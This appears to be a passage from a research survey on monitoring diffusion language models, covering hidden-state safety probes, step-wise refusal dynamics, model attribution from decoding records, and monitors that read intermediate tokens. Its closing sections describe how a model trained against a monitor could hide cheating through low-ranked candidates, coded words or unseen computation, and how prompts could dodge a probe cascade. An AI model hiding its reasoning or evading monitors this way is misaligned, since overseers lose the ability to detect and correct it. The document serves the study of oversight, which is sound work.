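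The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless requests. F1 combines the share of a detector's alarms that are right with the share of cases it finds. WildGuardMix includes many prompts written to get past safety training, and ToxicChat comes from real conversations.

| Model | WildGuardMix, last step | WildGuardMix, all steps | ToxicChat, last step | ToxicChat, all steps |
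|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B-Base | 83.7 | 85.3 | 74.6 | 76.3 |
| LLaDA-8B-Instruct | 86.6 | 87.6 | 76.0 | 77.2 |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 87.9 | 87.4 | 75.0 | 76.1 |
| LLaDA-2.0-mini | 76.1 | 79.4 | 79.8 | 80.8 |

Using all steps improved the score in seven of eight cases, and by 1.3 points on average across all eight. On ToxicChat, most of the gains are smaller than the variation between training runs. Liu and colleagues also trained the probes on WildGuardMix and tested them on other sets of labelled prompts. Using all steps lowered the score on OpenAI-Moderation by 1.5 points for one model and 2.5 for another, but raised it on ToxicChat by 4.0 and 1.3 points.

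This is the clearest available evidence of how much a trajectory adds, and the gain is modest. The result may not carry over to hallucinations, because the labels mark whether the prompt was harmful, and the full prompt is available from the first step. Averaging may help mainly by giving the probe several slightly different readings of the same request.

Liu and colleagues got more out of the trajectory by using it to decide which cases deserve a closer look. A linear probe draws a boundary between safe and unsafe, and the margin d measures how far a hidden state lies from it and on which side. The monitor counts the steps at which the margin is small:

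n = number of steps with |d| < τ

If the margins over five steps are 2.1, 0.3, −0.2, 0.1 and 1.5 and τ is 0.5, three steps have margins within τ of zero, so n is 3. When n exceeds a set limit, the monitor sends the steps from the first of these to the last, here steps 2 to 4, to a stronger probe. Otherwise, it uses the majority vote of the simple probe's outputs over all the steps.

Hesitation predicted the simple probe's errors well. The probe's F1 was 10 to 14 points lower on runs with at least one hesitant step than on runs with none, and about 30 points lower on the most hesitant runs than on the steadiest. The margin was also a better way to select hard cases for the stronger probe than the entropy or confidence of the model's word predictions. On cases selected by margin, the stronger probe was 12 to 14 percentage points more accurate than the simple one, compared with about 7 on cases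 selected by entropy or confidence.

The two-stage monitor scored between 83 and 90 on WildGuardMix and between 87 and 90 on ToxicChat, higher than every other probe in the study. It used fewer than a million parameters per prompt on average. On LLaDA-8B-Instruct, sending only the hard cases to the stronger probe added about 1 point, training that probe only on hesitant stretches added 0.5 to 1, and doing both added a little over 2.

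Llama Guard, a safety classifier with a billion parameters that reads only text, did as well as the two-stage monitor or better when Liu and colleagues trained it on the same data. It scored 89.9 on WildGuardMix and 90.4 on ToxicChat, about level with the two-stage monitor on most models. When trained on WildGuardMix and tested on other datasets, it scored 80.4 on ToxicChat and 74.5 on OpenAI-Moderation, while the two-stage monitor scored at most 75.3 and 70.5. The probes' main advantage is that they need so little computation that an operator can run them on every request.

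The study covers models of up to 16 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues don't know why hesitation occurs in some runs. They also warn that someone could write prompts that keep hesitation low, so that the stronger probe is never applied to them.

### Harmful text that disappears before the end

A model can produce harmful intermediate text and still give a safe final answer. Rahimi, Hirshel and colleagues (2026), in *Step-Wise Refusal Dynamics in Autoregressive and Diffusion Language Models*, gave three masked models 600 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. A language model judged whether the intermediate texts were harmful, and the researchers followed the runs in which at least one was.

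| Model | Later had a harmless text | Ended harmless | Ended harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 81% | 63% | 37% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 92% | 65% | 35% |
| Dream | 96% | 73% | 27% |

The last column is 100 minus the one before it. For LLaDA, 18 percent of these runs turned harmless for a while but ended harmful.

It is unclear what happened to the harmful words. According to the paper, the sampler keeps every token it commits, so it can't have erased any from the canvas. The judge may have read the network's complete predictions, including words the sampler then discarded, like the correct maths answers that Wang, Fang and colleagues saw disappear. Or the early words may have stayed and read as harmless once other words surrounded them. For example, "mix the two chemicals" looks alarming until "never" appears in front of it. A log that records committed tokens separately from predictions would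 show which explanation is right.

In this test, 63 to 73 percent of the runs that a monitor would have stopped at the first harmful intermediate text went on to end harmlessly. An operator who cares only about what users receive would do better to check the final text. The intermediate texts are more useful for judging how close a model came to complying, or for catching cases early enough to save computation.

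Rahimi and colleagues attribute part of the models' resistance to harmful prompts to the way diffusion samplers work. They ran LLaDA and LLaDA-1.5 with both diffusion and left-to-right sampling, using the same weights. Harmful prompts of every type succeeded less often with diffusion, by 2 to 60 percentage points. However, these models learned to write by diffusion, so left-to-right sampling may weaken their safety behaviour because it is unfamiliar.

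They also derive a signal from the hidden states that ranges from 0 (resembling refusal) to 1 (resembling compliance). They report that detectors built on this signal matched or beat existing defences with less than a hundredth of the added computation. In some harmful outputs, the signal moved partway towards refusal and back without any trace in the text. Their example is from Qwen, a left-to-right model, so these hidden shifts are not specific to diffusion.

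### Recognizing a model by its path

The order in which a model fills its canvas can also be used to identify the model. In *Every Step Counts*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) use decoding records to identify which diffusion model, or which version of one, produced a text. Confidence values alone worked poorly. Each new token changes the network's confidence in the others, so the values at different steps are largely redundant and obscure the structure of the run.

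Their alternative, the Directed Decoding Map, records how the decoding steps relate to one another. For each candidate model, they collect maps from its runs and fit a normal distribution to the values in each cell. They attribute a new map to the model under which it is most probable. If a cell has the value 0.8, and the mean is 0.7 for model A and 0.4 for model B, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for both, the log-likelihood from that cell is 7.5 higher for A. Adding up these differences over many cells can separate models that differ only slightly in each.

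The method needs the record of the run, so it can't identify which model wrote a text found online. It shows that the trajectory contains information about the model that produced it. A classifier trained on the same models' finished texts could help show whether this information is missing from the text.

### Why detection isn't reading

None of these detectors shows what the model was doing. Entropy curves contain no words, so runs about different subjects can have identical curves, and a run that moves from a right answer to a wrong one can look the same as a run that moves the other way. DeMTS sorts tokens into groups that help it classify, but the groups don't need to have a meaning that people can identify.

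In one of DynHD's examples, the question asked which state has a Disney beach resort once managed by Djuan Rivers. The model answered Florida, and the entropy rose again late in the run. Qian and colleagues suggest that the word "Disney" led the model to Florida and that the manager's name then conflicted with that answer. This is plausible, but it comes from reading the question. The entropy curve would look the same if the uncertainty had been about the wording of the sentence. To test the explanation, an analyst could remove "Disney" from the prompt or replace the manager's name, and check whether the answer and the late rise changed.

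Detectors can still help an analyst choose which steps to read. The steps TraceDet selects, or a run of low-confidence steps, could narrow thousands of canvases to a dozen. The analyst would still have to read the tokens in those canvases and test by intervention whether they mattered. Choosing steps this way would also miss intermediate work that the model wrote confidently, which it may still erase later.

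### Monitors that read the model's words

A language model used as a monitor can cite a sentence to explain its verdict, which makes it more like a human reader than an entropy-based classifier is. Engels and colleagues found that such a monitor did about as well on DiffusionGemma's finished outputs as on Gemma 4's, even though DiffusionGemma's written reasoning was shorter.

The equal scores are consistent with two explanations for DiffusionGemma's shorter reasoning. The model may need fewer words to convey the same information, or it may do some of its reasoning between denoising steps, where the monitor couldn't see it, and write down enough of the rest to pass these particular tests.

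They also provide little evidence about reasoning on a single canvas, because the responses in the test spanned many canvases. If a problem needs ten results in sequence and the model completes one per canvas, it must either keep each result that a later canvas needs in the text or work it out again. On a single canvas of 256 tokens, the model could produce all ten in successive passes and overwrite nine of them. A test of this would use problems that need several intermediate results, confine the reasoning and the answer to one canvas, and compare what a monitor can infer with and without the intermediate states.

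Engels and colleagues suggest also showing the monitor the top intermediate tokens, but nobody seems to have tested this. The main obstacle is length. A thousand-token answer with 12 steps per canvas and eight candidates per position produces about 98,000 token-probability pairs. Showing only the top prediction, and only when it changes, would reduce this to about 4,000 entries if each position changed four times. But this would leave out the second-ranked letters that changed DiffusionGemma's answer in the letter experiments.

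A cascade like the one in *D²-Monitor* might make it practical to use the full record. A probe would run on every answer, and the language model would read the intermediate tokens only when the probe was uncertain. How much computation this saves depends on how many cases the probe sends to the language model. If the probe missed an error with high confidence, the language model would never check that answer.

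A monitor like this could also lose its value if developers trained models on its verdicts. Suppose a model loses reward whenever the monitor detects signs of cheating in the intermediate tokens. The model can avoid the penalty by not cheating, but training would equally reinforce any change that hides the signs from the monitor. The model could shift the relevant information to low-ranked candidates that the monitor doesn't see, use harmless words as a code, or do the calculation within a single pass of the network. It might then cheat as much as before while its intermediate states showed fewer signs of it.

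DiffusionGemma's intermediate tokens are readable now partly because, as far as is known, its training didn't reward hiding them. Developers could keep the monitor's results out of training, or train against one monitor and keep a different one for evaluation only. If the training monitor stopped flagging cheating but independent checks of the model's actions still found it, the model would have learned to hide it.
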